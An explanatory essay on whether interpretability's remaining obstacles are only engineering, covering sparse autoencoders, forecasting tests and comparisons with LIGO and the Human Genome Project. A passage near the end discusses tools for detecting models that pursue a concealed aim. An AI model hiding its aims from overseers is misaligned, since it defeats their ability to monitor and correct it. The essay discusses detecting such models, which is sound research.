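# How to judge the claim that interpretability's remaining obstacles are only engineering

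## The claim and what it is about

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, as opposed to what it outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but not the model's rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code.

On 5 October 2023, the AI company Anthropic announced that its researchers had taken a very small language model, with a single layer of 512 neurons, and broken that layer's activity down into more than 4,000 parts. Most of these parts seemed to have one meaning each, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. Near the end of the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its researchers felt, for the first time, that the "next primary obstacle" to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". This implies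 a forecast that, if the science is in place, the rest is a matter of machines, money and staff.

### From activations to features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes on one number. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 numbers for each piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. That list is the layer's activation, and one can picture it as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. Researchers can record every number in the list, set any of them to zero and see how the output changes, but they can't translate the numbers into terms people understand.

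Interpreting a network one neuron at a time sometimes works, but often a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In Anthropic's small model, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), who worked on the same problem in parallel, described polysemanticity in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as one of the roadblocks to understanding networks, because it prevents a concise account of what the network does.

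The leading explanation in 2023 was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a concept that the model represents, which researchers usually treat as a direction in the space of activations. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Two features that overlap slightly interfere with each other when both are active. This does little harm when few features are active at once, as is usual in ordinary text, where a passage rarely combines DNA sequences, Hebrew and legal language. On this account, a neuron appears to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts because many feature directions partly overlap with it, and anyone who knew the right directions could tell the concepts apart.

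The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". One reason for caution is that neurons can mix meanings without superposition, so a neuron with several meanings is weak evidence for it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, gives an example with one neuron that either fires or stays silent. Suppose that four situations are equally likely and that each has its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model gets that word right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and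 the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training pushes the loss down, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

If features are overlapping directions, dictionary learning is a way to find them. It searches for a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used it to break down natural images and compared the pieces with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. The search is difficult because an activation of 512 numbers can be written as a sum of 4,096 candidate directions in countless ways. Only the requirement that few directions be active narrows the choice, and even then the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

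### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods and settled on a cruder one, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its internal units switched off. They chose it because it can train on billions of examples and because a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE is built much like a layer of the model, so its ability to recover features should be similar to the model's.

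For a single activation x, the calculation has three lines:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Df + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line turns the activation into features. x is the list of n numbers from the model's layer, and c is a list of n offsets that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. E is a table of weights with one row for each of the m features, and a is a list of m further offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets a feature be fully off. The result, f, gives the strength of each feature.

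The second line rebuilds the activation. Each column of D is one direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The SAE multiplies each direction by its strength in f and adds the results to get x̂, its copy of x. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most, n was 512 and m was 4,096.

The third line is the score that training minimizes, averaged over all examples. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of all the strengths and λ is a number the researchers choose to set the weight of the penalty. Every column of D must have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match, without setting any of the strengths to zero.

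A toy example illustrates the tradeoff. A layer has two neurons, and its dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets of zero. The layer produces the activation (3.1, 3.9). Three possible descriptions of this activation compare as follows.

| Strengths f | Copy x̂ | Squared error | Sum of strengths | L if λ = 1 | L if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5) | (3.0, 4.0) | 0.02 | 5.00 | 5.02 | 0.520 |
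| (0.175, 0, 4.875) | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 0.505 |
| (3.1, 3.9, 0) | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.700 |

The third description is the two neurons read one by one, and it is not the best at either value of λ. At λ = 1 the best description uses one feature and has a small error, while at λ = 0.1 the best uses two features and is exact. The activation itself doesn't determine which λ is right. A real SAE must also learn the directions, which is harder, and Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations.

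The results were good for so simple a tool. One of the authors scored how well explanations fitted 412 ranges of activity, without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. On a scale that ran to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the scorer could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median range of a feature got 12. Individual features also held up under closer tests. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where one feature is active, and no single neuron matches that feature. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's copies, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, though they advised readers to treat that figure with considerable caution.

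On the optimistic reading, the remaining obstacle was size. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE for one layer of 10,000 neurons, with a hundred features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model under study. They wrote that much of the research programme would now depend on solving "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". But in the same closing pages they wrote that even if SAEs fully solved superposition, there would be "at least one other fundamental barrier", the step from thousands of small findings to an understanding of the whole model. They also described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent, because they had no systematic way to tell whether the features they extracted were good. They had looked for a single number to guide them, as the loss guides ordinary machine learning, but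 had found none that satisfied them.

### How the claim changed

By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, a step it saw as both an "engineering challenge" and a "scientific risk". Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, published a month later, explained what the engineering had involved. One example was shuffling the data, since a sparse autoencoder must be trained on activations in random order, or it learns patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling is trivial when the data fit on one processor, but by the time of the 2023 paper the team had 100 terabytes. In its first large-scale method, every job read the entire data set to write out its own share, and a shuffle eventually took days. In the replacement, each job reads only a fraction of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, a hundred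 files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final order. They still need shuffling, but they are a hundred times smaller than the full data set, and a second or third pass finishes the task.

The other example was displaying features. For each of millions of features, the team wanted to find the passages that activate it most in a sample of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), plus a random selection of passages that activate it less strongly. The work had to run on many machines without each one loading everything.

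These are plainly engineering obstacles. Everyone knew what a correct shuffle was, the team took the idea from a blog post, and Anthropic said the problem was not novel. The post was also a job advertisement addressed to engineers. The interpretability team had 18 members and was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers. Such an advertisement naturally emphasizes problems that engineers can solve, so it is poor evidence about the other obstacles. It also claimed only that engineering would be "one of the major bottlenecks", which leaves room for others.

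In July 2024 Chris Olah, who had guided the 2023 research, took stock in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. Since progress on it had been significant, he listed the next five hurdles:

1. Missing features. Dictionaries capture only part of what a layer represents, and Olah thought that one with 13 million features was "only scratching the surface".
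2. Cross-layer superposition. A model may spread a feature over several layers, in which case a dictionary for one layer catches only a piece of it.
3. Attention superposition. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, may mix unrelated jobs just as neurons do.
4. Interference weights. Where directions overlap, some of the apparent connections between features are by-products of the overlap and do no useful work. Researchers need a way to separate them from the real ones.
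5. Zooming out. Somebody has to turn a mass of microscopic facts into an account of the model as a whole.

More computing power helps with the first of these. It is less clear how computing power alone would distinguish a real connection from an accidental one. In 2025, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes, suggested that this might be "the pivotal question" for whether anyone can analyse a whole model mechanistically. Olah, one of the people closest to the work, was nevertheless hopeful because the hurdles were relatively unexplored and people could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had blocked the work that came after it. Yet he described the task that would follow all five as understanding the network "now that you don't have fundamental barriers", so nine months after the announcement he still saw fundamental barriers ahead.

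A new version of the claim appeared in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire wrote that neurons in early models looked muddled because of "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues" (Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). The phrase explains how those neurons looked, though it is easy to misquote as a list of the obstacles that remain. The 2023 sentence rested on the belief of Anthropic's researchers that they had found a way to untangle the network, whereas Cammarata doubts that it was tangled in the first place. If he is right, the optimism of 2023 was justified, but partly for the wrong reason. Other researchers met the essay with both praise and scepticism, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review.

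The survey by Barez and colleagues, from the following month, is more careful. It lists ways that mechanistic explanations fall short (they are often incomplete, scale poorly and do not guarantee control) and describes these as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". This is much weaker than "engineering rather than science", because a problem can be open and solvable in principle but still need an idea that nobody has had.

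### Why the kind of obstacle matters

Anthropic's interpretability team told prospective recruits that it planned its research around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits Anthropic to reach certain safety milestones before it develops or deploys models above given levels of capability. Such a plan needs dates, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, set a target of 2027 in a 2025 essay. If only engineering remains, a forecaster can estimate such a date roughly as one would for a construction project, from the size of the job, the cost per unit and the rate at which costs fall. If a principle is missing, the budget is much less useful for forecasting, because doubling the staff may not produce the idea any sooner. And if researchers cannot agree on how to recognise success, they may be unable to show whether they met a deadline.

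A laboratory's view of whether the remaining obstacles are only engineering also affects funding and careers. A laboratory that believes in an engineering bottleneck hires people to build data pipelines, as Anthropic did in 2024. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress directly. The two teams chose different directions even though both knew the SAE literature well.

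## Restate the claim so that it can turn out false

When Anthropic called the next primary obstacle "engineering rather than science", it did not specify what would count as interpreting a large language model, or what method would achieve it, at what cost and by when. Without those details, no result can prove the claim wrong. If a dictionary misses half of what a layer represents, a supporter can reply that a bigger one will capture the rest, and if that fails, that a newer method will succeed. A sceptic can also avoid being proved wrong, by raising the standard for "interpreting" after each new result.

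### Goal, method and budget

Changing the goal can change the kind of obstacle, even when the object of study stays the same. In *Molecular engineering*, Eric Drexler (1981) argued that engineers could build machines out of proteins even though chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein folds. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, the units of a protein, allows some 10^1300 sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folds predictably, an engineer has 10^600 to choose from. A chemist must explain the proteins that exist, which are hard cases because natural selection tolerates mutations until a fold is barely stable.

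A trained language model resembles the natural protein because training favours whatever predicts text, whether or not people can understand the result. A researcher who is free to pick out the clearest features has something like Drexler's easier task, while one who must explain everything in an existing model has the chemist's. In a later book, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, Drexler adds that a scientist may see endless unknowns where an engineer with the same body of knowledge finds enough to do the job. That may partly explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew different conclusions from the same literature.

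A forecaster should name the method that is supposed to work at a larger size, such as sparse autoencoders, and decide in advance which successors count as the same method. Otherwise the claim is only that some method will work, which could come true through an idea nobody has had yet, and "only engineering" means that no such idea is needed.

The claim needs a budget, because almost any finite task is engineering if money and time are unlimited. For example, a computer could find out whether a logical formula with 300 yes-or-no variables can ever be true by trying every combination. The method and the test for success are both well known, but there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

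### Four kinds of obstacle

With the goal, method and budget fixed, a forecaster can ask what it would take to remove each remaining obstacle.

A proven limit is an obstacle set by a law of nature or a theorem, so it can't be removed. For example, nobody will build a machine that produces more energy than it consumes. A missing principle is an obstacle that needs knowledge nobody has yet, so no amount of funding is guaranteed to remove it.

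A measure is missing when there is no agreed way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, the computer scientist Michael Jackson retells an example from aviation. By about 1918 pilots were asking for aircraft that were stable, responsive and unsurprising to fly, but nobody knew which measurable properties of an aircraft would produce those qualities. Pilots, designers and instrument engineers took about 25 years to work out the answer, and it applied only to the standard aircraft of the time.

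An engineering obstacle is one where the principles and the measure of success are known, and only problems of scale, cost, labour or integration remain. It can still take a long time to overcome. Early metal aircraft had rivets with domed heads, which caused drag. Manufacturers knew they wanted rivets flush with the surface, but they had to sink the heads into a metal skin typically no more than a millimetre thick without weakening it. According to Jackson, several companies worked on this together from 1930 to 1950.

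The claim that only engineering remains is true if every remaining obstacle is of this last kind, and false if even one principle or measure is missing. A critic who refutes the claim this way has not shown that the goal is impossible, because only a proven limit is permanent. Aircraft designers, for example, eventually found out what pilots meant by good flying qualities. A missing measure can also hide other obstacles, because researchers who cannot recognise success cannot tell whether a larger budget is bringing them closer to it.

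### Limits that people only believe in

A barrier that has stood for decades is easy to mistake for a proven limit. Two problems in theoretical computer science illustrate the difference. In 3SUM, a computer receives n numbers and must decide whether any three of them add to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it receives a network of n points, with a length for each link, and must find the shortest distance between every pair of points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. Decades of work had produced only improvements too small to lower the exponents 2 and 3.

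From this experience, theorists hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent, and they used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard as well. As late as February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026) described the 3SUM hypothesis as a "long-standing barrier". Eight months later, one of its co-authors, Virginia Vassilevska Williams, and Alman solved the two problems in about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), using an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude had discovered. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before any overhead. That saving is useless in practice, but the hypotheses had ruled out any reduction in either exponent.

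Theorists had proved limits for both problems, but only for restricted kinds of method. For instance, any method that finds shortest paths only by comparing the lengths of paths needs on the order of n³ steps. That theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which converts the problem into counting triangles in a network without lengths and counts them by multiplying tables of numbers. The algorithm adapts a multiplication method from 1982 to perform only the operations needed for the entries one wants. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar adaptations of other methods and failed. A missing principle had looked like a limit, even though its main ingredient had been in print for 44 years.

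Long stagnation is still evidence that a problem is hard, and it should make a forecaster less confident of early success. But the forecaster should record which conclusions depend on it. The theorists did this well. Fischer (2026) explains in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that the results that rested on the two hypotheses no longer show that anything is hard, while the proofs that connect one problem to another remain correct. The hypotheses were also exact enough for a single algorithm to refute them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that they "were made to be tested", and a claim about interpretability should be testable too.

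The NP-hardness of exact dictionary learning is a mixed case. A theorem shows that a fast method for every instance would also solve many other problems quickly. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Even if they are right, a sparse autoencoder only needs a good approximation on the activations that a real model produces.

### What the word "engineering" promises

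Drexler calls arguments like the one about proteins "exploratory engineering". The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes his definition of it as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". The standard example is the rocket. In a passage in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler points out that early in the twentieth century nobody could build large aerospace vehicles, but the physics of propulsion was well understood and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure.

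The key relation fits on one line:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u is its exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses with and without fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, allowing for losses on the way up, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much with fuel as without it, which is demanding but feasible. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the argument for liquid fuels in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

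A forecaster can use exploratory engineering to show that a goal needs no new science and to force critics to be specific. Drexler broke his 1981 proposal into stages and wrote that anyone who called it infeasible had to maintain that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that complex machines could not consist of proteins, or that such machines could not build better ones from other materials. A supporter of the interpretability claim could set out a path to the goal in the same way.

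However, the method helps little with predicting dates. Hanson accepted that physical law allows what Drexler described, but objected that this "says little about how fast" anyone will get there. He guessed that the first 27 years had covered 10–30% of the distance, which left one to three centuries. Drexler's most detailed work, *Nanosystems* (1992), contains calculations for bearings, gears, motors and computers built to atomic precision. Three decades later, a student checked them in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024). Rintamaki thought the mathematics held up well enough to be interesting but found only a handful of relevant experiments, and puts part of the blame on a public quarrel and a loss of funding. A calculation from physics could not have predicted either. Epoch AI favours more work of this kind, but concedes that it selected successful examples and that including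 the failures might make the record look worse.

A second difficulty, specific to interpretability, is that exploratory engineering starts from known laws, and it is debatable whether the field has the right ones. Chemists in 1981 knew the laws that govern atoms but still could not predict how a protein would fold. Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position even though, as Anthropic noted in 2023 and an optimist can point out, they understand the arithmetic of a trained network exactly. Jackson quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's more general argument that a complete physical and chemical description of an object would not reveal whether it is a machine, how it works or what it is for. Interpretability researchers have measured trends, but they have no counterpart to the rocket equation for calculating how many features a given model contains.

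In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti distinguished two kinds of engineering design, normal and radical. In normal design, engineers know at the outset how the device works and what its usual features are, and they can expect a version built along those lines to succeed. Before the jet age, for example, aircraft engine designers took a four-stroke petrol engine with pistons for granted and tried to make it lighter or more powerful. In radical design, as with the first jet engines, engineers largely do not know how to arrange the device, or even how it works, and they have "no presumption of success". They aim for something that works well enough to justify further development.

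The difference between radical and normal design matters for the 2023 sentence because both are engineering, but a forecaster can predict a date from budgets and staff only for normal design. By Vincenti's standard, the sparse autoencoder of 2023 looks like successful radical design, since it worked well enough on a small model to deserve development. The car was at that stage in 1886. Karl Benz gave his first one a single front wheel, probably because he could not work out how to steer two, although a carriage builder had patented a solution some seventy years earlier. Cars were an international industry by about 1905, but Jackson says their design became normal only in the 1920s.

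Vincenti warned that the two kinds of design shade into each other, and they are much easier to tell apart afterwards than at the time. His distinction also concerns things that people design, whereas interpretability researchers design tools to investigate a model that nobody designed in detail. A tool with an entirely normal design can still reveal something surprising about the model.

### Six tests

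The following tests turn these distinctions into questions about evidence.

1. Has someone done the whole task on a small system? A larger budget multiplies what already exists, so a step that nobody has completed in miniature may hide a missing principle. Success with part of the task is not enough. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer, which could not show them whether features spread over several layers.

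2. Does every step to the goal use knowledge that somebody already has? To find out, a forecaster can write down the steps and ask who has carried out each one. "Separate the real connections from the accidental ones" describes a result without a method, and nobody can estimate the cost of a method that does not exist.

3. Can researchers trace the shortfall to its sources? Suppose that a dictionary fails to capture 20% of what a layer does. If 15 points are due to its size and 5 to unfinished training, more computing power should help with both. If nobody can explain the last 5 points, they may reflect something that no dictionary can express.

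4. Does a measured cost curve reach the goal at a price somebody will pay? Suppose that the share a dictionary misses shrinks in proportion to m^−α, where m is the number of directions. Cutting the share from 20% to 1% then requires 20^(1/α) times as many directions. That is 400 times as many if α is 0.5, but about 10 trillion times as many if α is 0.1. If part of the shortfall does not shrink at all, the curve may level off before it reaches the goal.

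5. Did researchers define success before they saw the results? Otherwise even honest researchers may settle on the measure that flatters their method. If they cannot write a definition that others accept, the obstacle is a missing measure.

6. Can outsiders reproduce the result? A result that depends on one team's unwritten skill, or on well-chosen examples, is a poor basis for a schedule. The 3SUM result passed this test quickly. In November 2026 Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, published a different algorithm that also beats n² and takes about five pages to explain.

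The claim is false if some step clearly needs knowledge that nobody has yet. If nobody has measured the cost curve, or no outsider has tried to repeat the work, the claim is only unproved.

A project can fail some of these tests and still succeed. Tsiolkovsky would have failed several of them in 1903, when nobody had flown even a small liquid-fuelled rocket and there was no cost curve. Supporters might therefore object that the tests are too strict, but the tests are meant to show whether a forecaster can treat the remaining work like a construction project, and in 1903 nobody could have done that for spaceflight.

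### Three versions of the 2023 claim

Anthropic's announcement gave evidence for the modest claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons. It also expressed a much more ambitious hope that researchers would eventually be able to "monitor and steer" a model's behaviour from the inside and so make it safer. The table separates three claims that the sentence could express, with illustrative thresholds and dates.

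| Version | Goal | Method | Budget and date | Obstacles it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable features | Raters who don't know which items are features find one clear meaning in most features sampled from one layer of a production model, and in far fewer neurons | Sparse autoencoder | One research team's budget, by the end of 2024 | Scale and cost |
| Near-complete coverage | Dictionaries replace the activations of all layers at once, and the model keeps 95% of the improvement in prediction that those layers provide | Sparse autoencoders or other sparse dictionaries | No more than the cost of training the model, by the end of 2027 | Scale and cost, a missing principle, a missing measure, possibly a proven limit |
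| Hidden aims | A tool flags 99% of models that pursue an aim they conceal, and at most 1% of the others | Any tool that relies on dictionary features | A tenth of the cost of training the model, by the end of 2027 | Scale and cost, a missing principle, a missing measure, possibly a proven limit |

The claim about readable features came close to passing all six tests in 2023. The method had worked on a small model, and researchers could already measure success with blinded scoring. The remaining work was mostly to scale the method up. Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, so the 2023 sentence was right on this reading.

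Near-complete coverage is harder, partly because errors can accumulate. If each layer's dictionary kept 99% of what matters and the losses multiplied, a model with 100 layers would keep only about 37%. Better, more expensive dictionaries might solve that, but features that spread over several layers may require a new idea. The 95% threshold is also only a rough stand-in for coverage, because nobody has a full list of a model's features to count against. A feature that is active once in ten million words hardly affects average prediction, so a dictionary could meet the target and still miss many rare features. If someone showed that many different dictionaries describe the same model equally well, that would be a proven limit, because "all the features" would have no single meaning.

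Detecting hidden aims does not require near-complete coverage, just as Drexler's engineer did not need to understand every protein. A few features might be enough if researchers knew which ones to look for. But nobody yet knows what hidden aims generally look like inside a model, or whether they correspond to features at all, so a principle may be missing. The measure is also in doubt. Researchers can test a tool on a model they trained to have a hidden aim, but an aim that arises by itself in ordinary training may look different, and nobody has a collection of confirmed natural cases to test on.

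Even the demanding error rates in the table may be too lax. If one model in a thousand had a hidden aim, a tool with exactly those rates would raise about ten false alarms for every true one. Rice's theorem, which a sceptic might also cite, is a proven limit on a different goal. It implies that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. A language model has a fixed size and reads inputs of limited length, so in principle someone could try every input. For such a system, the theorem leaves open whether a check that takes far less computation exists.

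## Compare it with past claims that held

Forecasters can get a starting probability from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Four projects could belong in one for interpretability: a detector for gravitational waves, the sequencing of the human genome, a new kind of light for printing computer chips, and error correction for quantum computers. In each case, supporters believed that the principles were in place, and respected scientists disagreed. Because all four have reached at least a narrow version of their goal, forecasters can use them to learn what a sound claim looked like in advance and how late it came true, but not to estimate how often such claims come true.

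### LIGO and the noise budget

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors in Louisiana and Washington State. According to general relativity, colliding stars and black holes send out waves that stretch space in one direction and squeeze it in another. Each detector is an L with arms 4 km long. A laser beam splits in two, travels down both arms, bounces off hanging mirrors and recombines. Any difference between the arms changes the brightness of the light that comes out. *GW150914* (Abbott 2016) reports that the first wave LIGO detected changed the distance between the mirrors by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, about 1/200 of a proton's radius.

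Anything else that moves the mirrors by that much can pass for a wave. The MIT physicist Rainer Weiss (1972), in *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna*, went through the possible disturbances one at a time, from ground vibrations to cosmic rays and magnetic storms, and estimated the size of each. Physicists call such a list a noise budget. Weiss's formulas and sample values give these figures for the five main rows, at two frequencies:

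| Source of noise | At 100 Hz | At 1,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, which makes the hanging masses swing | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Uneven arrival of photons from the laser | 100 | 100 |
| Ground vibration | 20 | almost 0 |
| Instability of the laser's frequency | 10 | 10 |
| Heat, which makes the masses vibrate internally | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,131 | 111 |

The figures are squares of the false motion, in units of 10⁻³⁵ cm² per hertz. Independent disturbances add as squares, so the largest row dominates the total. At 100 Hz, removing all ground vibration would lower the total by less than 2%. Cutting the swinging tenfold would lower it from 1,131 to 231, and so more than halve the false motion. At 1,000 Hz, the same improvement would achieve nothing, and the engineers should work on the laser.

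In a working detector, the budget also serves as a check. Martynov, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Advanced LIGO Detectors*, describe the calculation for each row:

L(f) = T(f) × N(f)

N is the strength of a disturbance at frequency f, as recorded by a separate sensor or predicted by a model. T is how strongly that disturbance reaches the detector's output, and L is the false motion that results. The researchers combine the rows and compare the total with the noise they measure. If the measured noise is larger, something is missing from the list.

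A budget also divides a hard task into separate specifications. At 10 Hz the ground moves about ten billion times as much as the detector can tolerate. Abbott reports that a chain of pendulums reduces this motion by a factor of ten million, and that the platform carrying them reduces it by another factor of a thousand. Separate groups can work on the two parts, and each group can tell when it has met its specification.

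LIGO's *Scientific Case for and Overview of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational Wave Observatory* (1986) came closest to claiming that only engineering remained, which Weiss had not claimed in 1972. After 14 years of work on prototypes, it argued, "the time has come to proceed with the final design and construction". It also acknowledged two gaps. For every type of source except colliding neutron stars, the strength of the waves or the number of sources was uncertain by several orders of magnitude, or the source might not exist. And the more advanced detectors would need many kilowatts of stable laser light, which no suitable laser could supply.

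The engineers eventually worked around the second gap by reusing light. Extra mirrors in the current detectors send it back and forth until 20 W from the laser builds up to nearly 100 kW in each arm. The noise budget did not cover the first gap, because it gives the smallest wave a detector can detect but not how often such waves arrive.

Many scientists were unconvinced. Even Kip Thorne, who later helped found LIGO, at first believed that physicists would not reach the necessary sensitivity in his lifetime, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The astrophysicist Tony Tyson told a congressional committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure the waves it was meant to detect, and that small projects would make better use of the money, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Many astronomers also opposed LIGO. Congress refused to pay for construction in 1990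 but agreed in 1991, according to AIP's *LIGO* (1999).

The sharpest technical objection was to the planned jump in size, from a largest prototype with 40 m arms straight to 4 km. Many scientists would have preferred to develop the technology further and build a 200-metre version first, according to a summary written for Congress and quoted in AIP's *CRS Analyzes Federal Big Science Projects* (1994). The project's leaders also disagreed about this. The Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Make Waves on Gravity Study Effort* (1993) reports that the project's manager, Rochus Vogt, once locked the physicist Ronald Drever out of his office after an exchange over whether to keep to the schedule or do more research.

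Supporters reasonably pointed out that a gravitational wave changes every length by the same fraction, so arms a hundred times as long give a hundred times the signal. Stan Whitcomb, who worked on the prototype, told Caltech in an interview that by about 1991 the prototype had reached the sensitivity that the full-size detectors would need. The remaining question was whether the noise would stay as low in a much larger machine.

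The early estimates of LIGO's dates and costs were far off. Early plans put the price at $50–60 million and the start of operation as early as 1991, according to AIP's *Searching for gravity waves with interferometers*. In its 1992 *Science* article, *LIGO*, the team promised searches from 1998, but they began in 2002. By then construction had cost nearly $300 million. LIGO estimated in its 1997 management plan that the first detectors might pick up several predictable events a year. Those detectors reached their design sensitivity and ran until 2010, but detected no gravitational waves.

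The upgraded detectors recorded their first wave on 14 September 2015. David Reitze (2016), in *Unlocking the Secrets of the Universe*, put the total American investment at $1.1 billion. The upgrade succeeded quickly because small gains in sensitivity greatly increase the volume of space a detector covers. A detector that can see four times as far covers about 4³, or 64, times the volume. Sixteen days of data gave a better chance of a detection than all the earlier runs combined. Tyson was therefore right about the first detectors but wrong about the observatory, which LIGO's planners had designed in 1986 to house several generations of instruments.

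Around 1991, when Congress was deciding whether to fund it, LIGO clearly passed three of the six tests. Researchers could trace the noise to its sources, they had set a sensitivity target in advance, and groups in Glasgow and Munich were building similar prototypes. LIGO passed the small-scale trial test only in part, because no prototype could detect a gravitational wave. Most steps relied on existing knowledge, but the brightest lasers did not. LIGO failed the test of having a measured cost curve, and its price rose about fivefold.

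When Martynov and colleagues added up the known sources of LIGO's noise in 2015, they found that the largest contribution between 20 and 100 Hz came from a source nobody had identified. LIGO still detected the gravitational wave because the team had measured the size of the unexplained noise and the signal stood above it. So a project can succeed even with an unexplained remainder. A sparse autoencoder's remainder is harder to judge because researchers can measure its size but don't know whether it contains what they are looking for.

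### The Human Genome Project

In 1986 the biochemist Walter Gilbert told a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that biologists could read the entire human genome for about $3 billion, or a dollar for each of its roughly 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. The geneticist David Botstein feared that the project would tie a generation of young scientists to one enormous programme. Others objected that less than 2% of the genome codes for proteins and that reading the rest would be a waste.

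A US National Research Council committee that included Botstein settled much of the dispute in 1988. It recommended $200 million a year for 15 years, but it wanted researchers to make maps, study simpler organisms and improve the technology before large-scale sequencing began. The project started in October 1990 with a target date of 2005.

The basic method already existed. Frederick Sanger had published a way to copy a piece of DNA so that the copies stop at random letters in 1977. A machine sorts the copies by length, and their last letters, read in order, give the sequence. One run reads several hundred letters. To read a longer stretch, researchers break many copies of it into pieces, read them, and use a computer to join the pieces where they overlap. By 1990 they had sequenced the complete genomes of viruses with more than 200,000 letters this way.

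The main remaining obstacle was price. Sequencing cost roughly $2 to $5 a letter in 1990, or $6–15 billion for the whole genome. The first five-year plan called for 50 cents a letter, although no measured trend showed that the price would fall that far. By late 2002 the project's laboratories were producing finished sequence for less than 9 cents a letter, or about $270 million for 3 billion letters. They still used Sanger's chemistry, but with better dyes, robots, and thin glass tubes instead of slabs of gel. Competition from Celera, a private company, also sped up their work after 1998.

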